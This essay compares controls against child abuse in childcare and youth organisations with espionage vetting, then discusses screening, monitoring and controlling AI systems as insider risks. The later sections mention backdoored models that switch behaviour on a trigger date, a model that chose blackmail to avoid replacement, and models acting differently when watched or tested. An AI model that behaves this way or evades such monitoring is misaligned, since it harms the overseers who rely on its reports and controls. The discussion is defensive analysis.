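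| Opportunistic | The offender gives in to a temptation that the setting offers | 41% | Often prevents the offence |
| Situational | Something in the setting sets off an impulse that the offender would not otherwise have had | 36% | Removing the trigger may be enough |

On these figures, fairly mild measures should prevent a great deal of abuse, because three-quarters of the offenders would not go to much trouble to offend. Even predatory offenders take easy opportunities, so a simple rule will stop some of their offences too.

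The weak point is that Wortley and Smallbone sorted the prisoners into rows by criminal record. Men with an earlier conviction for a sexual offence counted as predatory, men with earlier convictions only for other crimes as opportunistic, and men with no earlier conviction as situational. A man who had abused children for twenty years before his first conviction would therefore count as situational.

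Leclerc and Cale, in *Adult sex offenders in youth-oriented institutions*, studied 23 Canadian men who had abused children while working or volunteering as coaches, teachers, foster carers, scout leaders or in similar roles. On average, the men said they first offended at about 22, and police first arrested them at 42. At least 14 of the 23 had no earlier arrest of any kind, so sorting them by record would put those men in the mildest category. Yet every man reported at least three victims, and the average was 21.

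The proportions also largely reflect abuse in family homes. Nearly half of the Queensland men who answered the detailed questions had abused a child in their own family, and about 69% had offended in their own home. An organisation has to plan for the people who come to work there, and they may be a different mixture.

### Why offenders took the job

Three groups of researchers have asked men who abused children in organisations whether they took the work in order to reach children. Their answers seem to conflict:

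- Sullivan and Beech (2004) questioned 41 British men in treatment, most of them from religious institutions. As Leclerc and Cale report the results, 15% had chosen their profession specifically to abuse children and a further 42% said that abuse was at least part of the motive. Another 20% were unsure, and 25% said it had played no part.
- Erooga, Allnock and Telford (2012) questioned 19 British offenders. None admitted to taking the work solely for access, and 53% said they had been unaware of any sexual interest in children before they offended.
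- Of the 23 Canadians, 12 said they had chosen to work with young people in order to gain sexual access to them.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A man who took a job partly for access and partly because he liked teaching would answer "no" when asked whether access was his sole purpose. The sample of 19 was also so small that, even if 15% of all such offenders had taken the job solely for access, it would contain none of them about one time in twenty, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Erooga and colleagues' zero therefore hardly rules out Sullivan and Beech's 15%. The Canadian result, 52%, is close to the 57% in Sullivan and Beech's two groups combined. *Child sexual abuse in youth-oriented organisations*, a later paper about the same Canadians, overstates Sullivan and Beech's finding by giving 57% as the share who sought the work specifically for access, when most of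 those men called access only part of the reason.

Among the Queensland men who had abused children outside their own family, only 8% had joined a child or youth organisation to gain access. This appears to point the other way, but most of those men never offended through an organisation. About 20% had found children through an organised activity. If that group includes all of the 8%, two in five of the men in it had joined an organisation to gain access. Including men who found children through a church or a job lowers that proportion.

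All of these studies rely on caught offenders describing themselves, and they leave out men who haven't been caught. A man may deny planning because it makes him look worse, or admit to it because he thinks his therapist expects him to. The answers also depend heavily on when the men are asked. Sullivan and Beech's sample reported an average of 15 victims each at assessment and 48 during treatment. The results support only the rough conclusion that some offenders arrive intending to abuse, that perhaps half of those caught have that intention at least in part, and that many others seem to form it later.

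Offenders who arrive with intent can also wait. The 12 Canadians who had sought access spent an average of 512 days in the organisation before they first offended, and one waited five years. Most employers would have learned very little about them from a six-month probation. They stayed for an average of 16 years before anybody caught them.

Researchers who studied the Catholic Church found longer delays and explain them differently. Most priests who abused children did so more than ten years after ordination, typically after moving to a parish residence, where they had more contact with families and less supervision from other priests. Rayment-McHugh, McKillop and colleagues, in *Context matters*, read this as evidence that circumstances explain the onset of abuse better than a deviant motive does. Earlier abuse may also have gone undetected, as with the Queensland men. Either way, someone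 interviewing these priests when they entered the seminary would have been a decade too early to observe the change in circumstances.

### Keeping two adults in view of each other

The Boy Scouts of America introduced its two-adult rule, called two-deep leadership, in the 1980s. The best-known example in childcare is Dutch. In 2010 police identified an Amsterdam childcare worker who had abused at least 87 children, all under four. At the time, Dutch centres did not have to arrange for staff to supervise one another. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Woodlock, Olejníková and colleagues, 2026), the authorities responded with a "four eyes" principle under which no worker should be alone with a child.

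Victoria's Rapid Child Safety Review, which followed the Melbourne charges, considered the same rule. Its chapter on the rule, the Victorian Government's *Improve the centre environment*, defines "four eyes" as having two adults who can see each other whenever they are with children. Childcare providers and others repeatedly told the reviewers that this was the most effective safety measure a centre could take. That was the opinion of experienced people, and nobody had measured how well the rule worked. Australia's national childcare law did not require the practice, although good centres said they already followed it.

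The two-adult rule makes offending harder because an offender would need either a colleague's help or a moment when the colleague was not looking. It also protects staff, who have a witness if someone wrongly accuses them. But the rule is hard to follow all day. Small centres, especially rural ones, do not have enough staff at every hour. Children also need some privacy during nappy changes and in the toilets, so it is awkward to insist on a second adult in the places where a carer is most likely to be alone with a child.

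Staffing law can also undermine the two-adult, or "four eyes", rule by allowing centres to leave an educator alone with children. Australian centres must have a minimum number of educators for the number of children, but inspectors count educators across the whole building, under what the sector calls the "roofline" rule. A centre with three rooms that needs six educators complies even if five of them are in two of the rooms and the sixth is alone in the third. Some providers reportedly used this flexibility to save on wages. Requiring more staff would not by itself solve the problem, as the Victorian Government review points out, because the extra educator could also end up alone. The review called for a national review of staffing that would prioritise the four eyes rule, and for governments to promote the rule as better practice in the meantime.

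A two-adult rule that staff follow nearly all the time protects children much better against impulsive offenders than against predatory ones. In a 38-hour week, 95% compliance still leaves almost two hours in which a carer is alone with children. If someone would offend only when a rare impulse struck while they were alone with a child, cutting that time by 95% removes most of the danger. A predatory offender only needs to find out when the two hours fall, or to volunteer for the early shift. Making the gaps unpredictable would help, as would giving the early shift priority for a second adult.

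A second adult may not deter an offender just by being present. Research on what criminologists call guardianship, which Rayment-McHugh and colleagues summarise, suggests that bystanders must also be willing to watch and intervene, and know enough about the setting to recognise odd behaviour. Organisations can discourage them from intervening. In South Australia, a woman reported her concerns about a male colleague who was later convicted of abusing children in state care. She then recorded 18 incidents of intimidation, and her superiors promoted him to be her supervisor. At an English nursery, a woman who abused children was a friend of the manager, and staff said they felt powerless to object. Woodlock and colleagues argue that co-workers trusted both offenders too much, the man because childcare centres prize their few male staff and the woman because people assume that women are safe.

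Many offences also happen where no colleague could be watching. Only 5 of the 23 Canadians reported abusing a child on the organisation's premises, while 12 had used their own homes. For sports clubs and scout groups, a rule that covers only the clubhouse therefore misses much of the risk, and rules about lifts in private cars, overnight trips and private contact with families may do more. In the six childcare cases that Woodlock and colleagues examined, by contrast, much of the abuse took place at work during ordinary care, where a second adult in the room would have been directly relevant.

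### Sightlines

A two-adult rule is easier to keep in a building where people can see one another. The cheapest improvements in the Victorian Government review involve moving furniture, such as turning a changing table round or shifting a display that blocks the view. Glass doors and panels cost more. Older centres often have awkward layouts, and heritage rules may stop owners from changing them. The reviewers wanted the federal government to fund the building work, with centres and landlords contributing according to their means.

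Sightlines have an advantage over a rule about conduct because a glass panel is still there when half the staff are ill. But the panel adds nothing if nobody is on the other side to look through it. The review therefore treats staffing as the first priority and building design as a support for it.

Hardly anyone has tested how sightlines affect the rate of abuse. Rayment-McHugh and colleagues describe the effect of environmental design on child sexual abuse as under-researched. They cite a recent study by Chiu and colleagues, which asked perpetrators of sexual violence which measures they thought would work. The perpetrators rated visibility, motion-sensitive lights and cameras among the most effective, particularly in public places. Their views are useful because they have direct knowledge of what deters offenders, but the study recorded opinions rather than measuring rates of abuse, and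 findings about public places may not apply to a childcare room.

### Cameras

Cameras are the most disputed of the three controls. A national childcare authority had already decided against recommending more of them. It cited Israeli research in early childhood settings, which concluded that cameras seem to prevent harm but do not, and guidance from Australia's disability regulator that cameras may capture abuse but do not prevent it. The Victorian Government review repeats both statements.

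The guidance is advice to service providers, and the review doesn't compare abuse rates in centres with and without cameras, so both support less than they appear to. There is some reason to think that cameras deter certain offenders, since the Amsterdam worker chose workplaces without them and the perpetrators whom Chiu and colleagues questioned rated them highly. But a camera that drives an offender to a different nursery may not prevent any abuse.

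The case for using cameras in investigations is stronger. Regulators in New South Wales had used footage in several investigations. People told the Victorian reviewers that footage can also support staff who want to report a colleague anonymously, because the evidence then doesn't depend on a named witness. But searching footage is slow unless investigators know roughly when something happened. Babies and toddlers usually can't tell anyone, so investigators are least likely to know when to look in centres with the youngest children.

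Objectors warned that hackers could obtain footage of children, and asked how a small community nursery could protect its data when airlines and telephone companies had failed to. They expected offenders to use blind spots, and feared that staff would become less watchful if they relied on cameras. Spending on cameras also leaves less money for carers. Weatherill and White concluded that staffing should come first and proposed a national trial. Woodlock and colleagues favour cameras in most areas of a centre, with privacy safeguards, but share the worry about complacency.

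The proposed trial would focus on how useful cameras are to regulators and police. It could show that footage helps convict offenders without showing whether fewer children come to harm. To find out whether cameras reduce harm, the organisers would also have to compare how often abuse or suspicious conduct occurred in similar centres with and without them.

### Whether abuse has fallen

In 2006 Wortley and Smallbone knew of no study that had measured sexual offending before and after a change in the setting, and they called their own proposals speculative. Researchers have since looked for indirect evidence by asking people of different ages about their childhoods.

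*Child Sexual Abuse and Boundary Violating Behaviors in Youth Serving Organizations* (2024), a US study by Luciana Assini-Meytin of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues, compared 3,174 people aged 18 to 22 with 3,237 aged 32 to 36. Across both groups, 3.75% had experienced sexual abuse in a youth organisation, which here includes schools, sports, religious bodies and arts programmes. The researchers paid particular attention to six large organisations: 4-H, Big Brothers Big Sisters, the Boys and Girls Clubs, the Boy Scouts, the Girl Scouts and the YMCA. Among survivors, 44.5% of the older group and 29.1% of the younger group reported abuse in one of these six.

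These percentages are shares of survivors, so they can fall even if no abuse was prevented. Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 older people were abused in an organisation, 18 of them in the big six, which is 45%. If 40 in every 1,000 younger people were also abused, but only 12 of them in the big six, the share is 30% and the six have improved. The share would also fall to about 30% if the number abused in the big six stayed at 18 while the number abused elsewhere rose from 22 to 43, although abuse in the big six would not have fallen.

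The National Children's Alliance's *How Are Youth-Serving Organizations Keeping Kids Safe?* reports a more direct figure from Assini-Meytin, who said that sexual abuse by adults in the six organisations was 20% lower in the younger group. Schools, sport and religious organisations showed no comparable decline, and in some cases sexual misconduct had increased. This contrast is the best available evidence that organisations' own actions can reduce abuse. If Americans had simply become more alert to abuse, or if younger adults were slower to recognise what had happened to them, we would expect similar changes in every kind of organisation.

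The contrast has weaknesses. The six organisations volunteered their documents and may have been unusually committed to child protection. Children may also have spent less time in them than the older group did, which would lower the number of victims without making each hour there any safer. An increase in misconduct elsewhere could partly reflect texting and social media, which gave adults new ways to contact pupils.

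Even if the six organisations did make children safer, the survey cannot show which measure was responsible. The organisations restricted private contact between adults and children, but they also limited gifts, lifts and messages, wrote codes of conduct and trained staff. *Preventing and Responding to Child Sexual Abuse* (Assini-Meytin, Kaufman and colleagues, 2021) groups the measures youth organisations were taking into eight themes, including screening and hiring, monitoring, training and the reporting of abuse. If an organisation introduces a two-adult rule in the same years as background checks and a reporting line, and its rate of abuse falls, any or all of these measures could be the cause. The measures may also depend on one another. For example, training may lead the second adult to speak up.

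Much of the abuse reported by the same two groups of Americans falls outside these organisational controls. Assini-Meytin, Fix and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Contact Child Sexual Abuse Victimization in the US*, found that 21.7% had experienced sexual abuse involving physical contact in any setting, with similar totals in both age groups. Adults had abused 9.7% of respondents and other young people 16.9%, with some respondents abused by both. Abuse by young people was more common in the younger group (18.8%) than in the older group (15.1%). Rules that stop adults from being alone with children do little to prevent one teenager from abusing another in a changing room. US guidance by McKeen, Ingram and colleagues (2025), *Preventing and Responding to Child Sexual Abuse in Youth-Serving Organizations*, therefore treats harmful sexual behaviour among young people as a separate priority,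 alongside staff selection, supervision and safe spaces.

The decline was steeper in Australia. Hunt, Mathews and colleagues used a national survey of 8,503 people in *The prevalence of child sexual abuse perpetrated by leaders or other adults*. Among men aged 65 and over, 2.2% said that an adult in a religious organisation had sexually abused them in childhood, compared with 0.2% of men aged 16 to 24. The estimates are based on only 27 cases in the whole survey, and the figure for the older men could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.3%, but that range does not overlap with the range for the youngest men.

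Hunt and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. Fewer families were religious, so fewer children met clergy. Parents became less deferential and more watchful. The number of priests fell, and the number of especially prolific offenders may have fallen with it. Organisations also adopted stronger policies, including efforts to keep high-risk people out. These policies combined screening with environmental control, so even if they accounted for the whole decline, we could not tell how much of it was due to screening.

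The fall in church membership does not seem large enough to explain the change alone. Most of the reported abuse took place in Catholic organisations. The share of Australians who call themselves Catholic fell from 26% in 1981 to 20% in 2021, while the abuse rate fell by about nine-tenths. Membership is an imperfect guide, though, because a child who is nominally Catholic but never serves at the altar or boards at a church school has little contact with priests.

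The timing also makes it hard to credit Australia's background checks with the fall. The rate was already down to 0.8% among men aged 45 to 64, all of whom had turned 18 before New South Wales started the first Working with Children Check in 2000. The size of this early fall is uncertain because the samples are small, but if it was real, something other than the checks caused it.

The decline extends beyond religion. *Child sexual abuse by different classes and types of perpetrator* (Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2023) gives figures, reproduced by Hunt and colleagues, showing that 2.8% of Australians aged 45 and over reported childhood abuse by an adult in any kind of institution, compared with 0.5% of those aged 16 to 24. Some of the youngest respondents were still under 18, and others may not yet have been ready to tell an interviewer, but delayed disclosure would have to be very common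 to explain the whole difference. Australian children probably became safer from adults in institutions, but these surveys cannot distinguish between the possible reasons.

### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

An offender who cannot act in one place may try another, which criminologists call displacement. Suppose a two-adult rule prevents 60 incidents a year in the centres that adopt it, but 20 of those happen in other centres instead. The rule then prevents 40 incidents overall, but researchers who studied only the centres with the rule would count 60.

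Wortley and Smallbone expect displacement to vary with the type of offender. They think the danger is minimal for opportunistic offenders, who give in to a temptation but have no particular reason to look for another. Predatory offenders are the most likely to move, because they are prepared to make a considerable effort. This is a reasonable inference from how Wortley and Smallbone define the types, but they did not measure it.

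The closest thing to direct evidence is a single case, the Amsterdam worker who chose workplaces without cameras. The stable national total in the American surveys doesn't show whether abuse moved from the big six to other places. If 3.75% of both age groups suffered abuse in an organisation, the fall in the big six's share amounts to only about 0.6% of the population. The margin of error on a comparison of the two national totals is around two percentage points, so the total could look stable whether or not the abuse had moved.

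A control may move abuse elsewhere, which is a reason to apply it everywhere at once. If only the better nurseries require two adults to be present, a predatory carer can apply to the others, whose children may then be at greater risk than before. A national rule prevents this, but the carer could still babysit privately, where no nursery can supervise them.

### The setting compared with screening

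Environmental controls reach people whom a criminal-record check would miss. The proportion of offenders a check would miss is less certain than the usual claim of "most" suggests. In the Canadian sample, 78% had no earlier arrest for a sexual offence. In Sullivan and colleagues' 2011 British sample, 84% had no earlier sexual conviction, but in Sullivan and Beech's sample the figure was 37%. A record check might have caught a minority of the first two groups and a majority of the third, if the convictions came before the men took up the work.

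Nobody has measured how much abuse screening or changes to the setting prevent on their own, so we cannot conclude that changing the setting prevents more. Reviewers engaged by the Royal Commission found no rigorous test of screening. One comparison between American organisations gave encouraging results for changes to the setting, but those organisations had changed their screening too. Woodlock and colleagues found that internal safeguards had uncovered none of the six serial offenders they studied, and that police had found most of them through abuse material. That is a serious failure, but the researchers selected cases in which abuse had continued long enough to harm at least five children, which excludes any case where a watchful colleague stopped someone on the first occasion.

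Whether a record check or a two-adult rule is more useful probably depends on the offender. Refusing to employ a man with a conviction for abusing children is cheaper and more certain than watching him for thirty years, and predatory offenders are the most likely to find the gaps in a two-adult rule. If someone has no record but might offend in some circumstances, a check will find nothing, while the presence of a second adult may be enough to prevent abuse. An organisation cannot tell in advance which kind of person will apply.

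A trial that measured the two-adult rule's effect on abuse itself would have to be impractically large, as would a trial of screening. Researchers could instead count the lesser breaches that sometimes precede abuse, such as giving a child presents or arranging private contact outside the organisation. Assini-Meytin's survey already asked about behaviour of this kind. These breaches should be more common than abuse, so a trial that introduced the rule in some centres a year before others could have a realistic chance of detecting a change. It would also need to record conduct in the centres still waiting, in case staff whom the rule inconvenienced had moved there.

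## Security vetting of staff, and proposals to vet AI systems the same way

A childcare applicant can do little to prepare for a search of police records. Vetting for secret government work goes further, and in some US agencies it includes a lie-detector test, which a person can practise. In March 1985, Ana Montes, then a part-time graduate student, travelled to Cuba on false passports to train as a spy. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, recounts that Cuban agents trained Montes and the friend who had recruited her to communicate by encrypted radio, and gave them practice lie-detector tests to help them pass a real one. Montes later became the top Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, with access to highly classified information. She reported to Cuba for 17 years, until her arrest in September 2001.

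Montes had agreed to spy before she began her intelligence career, so she was hiding her intent from the start. A check for past convictions would not have exposed her, and she had rehearsed for the polygraph, the part of vetting meant to detect lies.

### Clearances and the polygraph

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. US officials assess applicants against 13 guidelines, which cover areas including loyalty, foreign ties, debts, drinking, drug use, crime and the handling of protected information. They consider far more than Victoria's screening authority did before the 2025 reforms.

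Some agencies add a polygraph test. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, mainly with staff screening in mind. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as lying, so the charts are ambiguous. The committee also found little research on screening itself. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned a specific incident, typically a mock crime, about which the examinee knew exactly what a truthful answer would be. Screening questions have to be vaguer. Honest employees who are asked whether they have ever revealed a secret to someone unauthorised may start wondering about a conversation years ago.

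The committee then calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar's chart will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person's nine times out of ten. The agency still has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails.

| Of 10,000 employees | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent staff |
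|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. With the second, they would have only 41 suspects, but 8 of the 10 spies would keep their access and have a passed test on file. An employee who passed at the second threshold would still have about a 1 in 1,245 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

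If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, an index of 0.90 gives about 1,660 false alarms at the first threshold and 40 at the second, close to the committee's numbers. But 0.90 is a generous assumption. The median in the laboratory data that the National Research Council collected was 0.86, which would give about 2,460 false alarms at the first threshold on the same bell curves. The committee thought accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower than in tests about specific incidents.

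None of this takes into account training like Montes's. The committee found that some countermeasures apparently work under some laboratory conditions, and that major spies have the strongest reasons to learn them. If the people a test is meant to catch are also the most likely to prepare for it, its average accuracy overstates how well it detects them.

Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for anyone who tests positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the committee advised agencies that keep it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. It also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions, much as the Royal Commission warned about false comfort in childcare.

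The committee did think polygraphs probably deter some wrongdoing and prompt some confessions. This depends on people believing the test works, so a frank account of its accuracy could weaken the deterrent. Congress told the Department of Energy to take the review into account when revising its polygraph programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still set out options ranging from expanding the programme to ending it.

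### When spies turned

Few known spies started as Montes did. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department without authorisation. It found evidence that nine had sought a particular job in order to do it, and none for the other 74. It concluded that the overwhelming majority turned after joining, and described thorough background investigations as "just the start" of a security programme.

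An earlier US project interviewed convicted spies in prison. None of the 30 who took part had entered a position of trust intending to spy, according to Fischer's *Espionage*. By the rule of three, finding no such case among 30 people is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%, so the result doesn't seriously conflict with nine in 83 (about 11%). The prisoners had also agreed to be interviewed, and spies trained by a foreign service may be less willing to talk.

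Both studies probably understate how many spies arrive with a plan, because they cover only people who were caught, and a trained agent should be harder to catch. Jaros and colleagues also worked from public sources, which may lack evidence of someone's intentions at 25 only because nobody asked. Like the childcare figures, the studies leave out any would-be offenders whom vetting turned away, so they can't show that vetting fails. But even a faultless check at entry would have missed many people in these studies who later did serious harm, because they had nothing to hide at that point.

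Something usually happened between joining and deciding to spy. A CIA article on the psychology of spies describes a combination of personal vulnerabilities, a life crisis and an opportunity. In 20 of the 83 Defense Department cases, trouble at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision. *Understanding insider threats* (2015), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), lists poor management and ineffective grievance procedures among the factors that raise the risk. An agency that vets people only when they apply will miss problems that its own managers cause later.

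Jaros and colleagues also compared the offenders' conduct before arrest with the 13 clearance guidelines. All 83 matched at least one, but the most common matches were for conduct such as breaking the rules on protected information, which by then was usually the crime itself. Only 12 matched the guideline on alcohol, 12 the one on drugs and 21 the one on finances, although money was a motive for 40. Most of those 40 seem to have been motivated by greed rather than debt.

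Warning signs visible to colleagues looked more useful. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. But the study had no comparison group of honest employees, so we can't tell from it how much suspicion such signs deserve. Plenty of people divorce, lose a promotion or behave oddly for a while without stealing anything.

### Measures before and after trust

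If people can turn against an organisation after they join, it needs to keep managing that risk after it hires them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, describe how it might do so. Paul Martin used to run the British agency that became the NPSA, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They define trusting a person as giving them access to something valuable, and an insider as someone who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

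They sort protective measures into three groups:

- Pre-trust measures come before the organisation grants access. They include checks on identity, criminal record, education and work history, and sometimes on debts, associates and psychological health.
- In-trust measures apply afterwards. Examples are software that flags unusual activity on a network, confidential channels for reporting a colleague, and "aftercare", meaning continued attention to how employees are coping.
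- Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both. A reporting channel is of little use if staff expect managers to ignore or punish them for using it.

Pre-trust measures are screening, while in-trust measures are mostly monitoring, though some also involve screening, such as when an agency re-examines an employee's finances after five years. Martin and Mercer treat access restrictions separately. They warn about "privilege creep", where people change jobs but keep their old access rights, and say a determined insider can usually get round access controls.

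Martin and Mercer, like Jaros and colleagues, stress that most known insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A pre-trust check can therefore be accurate when it is done but wrong five years later. In-trust measures, which apply after someone joins, are meant to cover that gap, though Martin and Mercer concede that the evidence for much of personnel security is limited.

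Even an obvious in-trust measure can be hard to apply. In 1985 a commission recommended making bags subject to search at Defense Department sites. The department didn't adopt the idea, presumably because searches were impractical with more than 25,000 people passing through the Pentagon each day. Brian Regan, who was arrested in 2001, had carried out more than 20,000 pages in a gym bag. Jaros and colleagues recommended random inspections and fewer places where staff can print sensitive material.

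### Who wants to apply this to AI, and what they ask for

Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity" in their definition and apply the same framework to AI systems. They accept that none of the checks on a job applicant transfers directly, but they suggest some rough equivalents:

| Check on a job applicant | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| CV | A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results |
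| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep |
| Nationality and education | Where the system was designed and trained |
| Associates and debts | The training data, and the values developers instil in later training |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of a model's "personality", with patchy results so far |

Comparing a model card to a CV is useful partly because vendors write their own model cards, as candidates write their own CVs. Martin and Mercer say that users should treat vendors' claims with caution until someone independent has verified them. Once a system is deployed, they want organisations to monitor it as they monitor staff, and to have models from different vendors check one another's output. They also ask researchers to develop better tests of whether a system follows instructions and resists subversion,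 and they urge extreme caution in deploying fully autonomous systems.

Their framework allows for AI systems that "turn" as well. A system might behave differently after it encounters new data, after well-meaning developers have changed its instructions many times (which they call "prompt-rot"), or after an outsider slips it malicious instructions.

In June 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, addressed more specific requests to the US government. In a memorandum written with the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that AI models now run on classified military networks and that more than 1.3 million people have used the military's GenAI.mil platform. Yet most US insider-risk rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model with the same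 access. The memorandum asks for at least three things:

1. Adversarial tests of each model in the particular setting where an agency will use it, to learn whether it can and would misuse its access.
2. Continuous monitoring of deployed models, with prompt reporting and blocking of harmful actions.
3. Control measures that prevent harm even from a model that has evaded both the tests and the monitoring.

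The first request is for screening, the second is for monitoring, and the third would presumably rely heavily on access restrictions. Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and to set procedures for containing such a model, withdrawing its permissions and formally reviewing the case. They say an agency should keep checking a model's reliability rather than judge it only once, when it buys the model.

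These requests are sensible but general. The memorandum contains no list of disqualifying behaviours and no standard for how good a monitor must be. Apollo also asks the government to deal with AI insiders as it has "successfully done" with human ones, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's own examples, including Montes and Edward Snowden. Apollo has an interest in these requests, since it carries out the kind of testing it recommends.

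Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. The harm may well be similar, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it. But people and models differ in several ways that affect which precautions would work.

### Many copies of one model

If an agency employs 1,000 analysts and each has an independent 1% chance of harmful intent, about ten will have it, and the number will almost certainly be neither zero nor several hundred. Suppose the agency instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of a hidden fault. The expected number of faulty workers is still ten, but because the copies share any fault, there is a 99% chance that none are faulty and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

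Martin and Mercer do not discuss this difference, but it undermines one of the oldest precautions, which is to require two people to approve an action. On the same assumption, both people will have harmful intent in only one pair in 10,000. With two copies of one model, both will have it in one pair in 100, so the second copy adds no protection against the shared fault. The suggestion that models from different vendors should check one another therefore makes more sense, although models trained on much the same text may share some faults.

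A shared fault can also appear in every copy of a model at once. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier version of their article, mentions an experiment in which researchers trained models to start behaving differently on a certain date, and further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If an agency deployed such a model, every copy would change on the same day, whereas human employees rarely misbehave on the same day unless someone has organised them.

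AI systems are easier to screen than staff in some ways. One thorough examination covers every copy of a system, so an agency can afford to spend far more on it than on vetting a single analyst. If one copy misbehaves, the agency learns something about all the others and can withdraw them together, whereas Montes's employers learned very little about their other analysts from catching her.

Copies do not always act alike, because they receive different instructions, tools and data. A fault may therefore appear in one office but not in another. Copying generally makes thorough screening before deployment more worthwhile, but it also makes a missed fault more harmful. The greater harm strengthens the case for environmental controls, provided they don't depend on another copy of the same model.

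### Testing, replay and inspection

Martin and Mercer note that language models suit testing because testers can run large numbers of automated trials very quickly. Nobody can give a human applicant the same polygraph test 5,000 times, because the applicant would get tired, remember the questions and eventually object.

Testers can also restore a model to its state before a decision, change one detail, such as whether a manager is said to be reading the log, and run it again. Repeating this many times shows how much that detail affects the decision. Investigators could not rerun Montes's decisions in 1985 to see how she would have behaved without a Cuban recruiter.

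The polygraph's accuracy is hard to measure in field studies because researchers seldom know for certain who was lying. AI developers can avoid this problem by measuring how often a test detects models that were deliberately made unsafe, like those Kaur describes. The measured rate may be too high, however, if faults that developers insert on purpose are easier to find than those that arise by accident.

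Inspecting a model's internals goes beyond anything in personnel vetting, but it is incomplete. Researchers can locate where a model represents certain information and read the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out. Martin and Mercer caution that this text may not describe how the model reached its answer, just as people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong.

This difference strengthens screening more than any other. But extra trials help only if they resemble the situations that matter, and a model may behave differently when it sees signs that it is being tested. It may also have been prepared somewhat as Montes was. Martin and Mercer point out that a model's training data may include every publicly known insider case, and it could also include published descriptions of the tests.

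### Careers, prison and the fear of being caught

Much of what restrains human insiders does not appear in security logs. *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an essay by Heuer from a US Defense Department research centre, lists four conditions for betrayal: an opportunity, a motive, the ability to overcome one's inhibitions, and a triggering event. Most people with a clearance have the opportunity, and many have a motive. Heuer thinks betrayal is still rare because of moral values, loyalty and the fear of being caught. That fear is reasonable, since 47% of the Americans arrested for espionage over a 20-year period were caught within their first year of spying.

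An AI model has no career, family or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. They discuss deterring the people who might plant or manipulate an AI insider, not the system itself.

Threatening to replace a model could even make matters worse. In one experiment, a model given a choice between being replaced and blackmailing its user chose blackmail. The test was contrived and left the model no ethical option. Still, people can also react badly to threats, as the cases of the 20 offenders with trouble at work suggest.

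Vetting and monitoring lose some of their value when they cannot deter. Vetting discourages some people who expect to fail it from applying, but a model doesn't decide whether to apply. Monitoring improves employees' behaviour even when it detects nothing, because they behave better if they believe someone reads the logs. Models may also behave differently when they appear to be observed, but an organisation cannot assume that this works as fear of prison does, so it has to expect monitoring to prevent only the harm it detects in time to stop.

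Access restrictions lose the least when applied to AI systems instead of staff, because they act on opportunity, the first of Heuer's conditions. A model that cannot reach a file can't leak it, whether or not it fears the consequences. Developers try to instil some equivalent of moral values and loyalty through training, and may succeed, but screening would have to test for this, among other things.

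### New versions

An analyst's twenty-year record belongs to the same person who holds the job today, even if that person has become bitter. AI developers replace their models often, and a new version may differ from the old one in ways that nobody intended. The old version's good record is therefore evidence about a related but different system. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades bring additional risk if organisations examine them less closely than they examined the original system.

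An AI model that is in use only briefly can still have a long record, because a widely used model may complete more tasks in a week than an analyst does in a career. But that record only partly applies to the next version, and people are most likely to carry over old permissions without thinking when that version arrives. A single update can therefore give a nearly unknown system all the permissions its predecessor had, whereas privilege creep in an office, where employees keep access from their old roles, builds up over years of job changes.

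On the other hand, a model whose internal settings stay fixed is not affected by events such as divorce or debt, which can make an employee a greater security risk. Its behaviour can still change when its instructions, tools or data change, but an organisation can record most of these changes and repeat its tests after each one. Re-vetting every analyst after every dispute with a manager would be much harder.

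Frequent replacement of AI models makes their track record a weaker reason for trust, but it makes repeated screening more practical than it is with people. It also strengthens the case for controlling the environment, because limits on what any model may access still apply when a new version arrives.

### Speed

Regan needed many trips with a gym bag to remove his documents, whereas an AI agent with an ordinary network connection could send the text of 20,000 pages in seconds. Human insiders usually take long enough for somebody to notice. Of the 79 Defense Department offenders whose careers Jaros and colleagues could date, 47 were active for more than two years, which is a poor result for the department but gave coworkers years in which to become suspicious.

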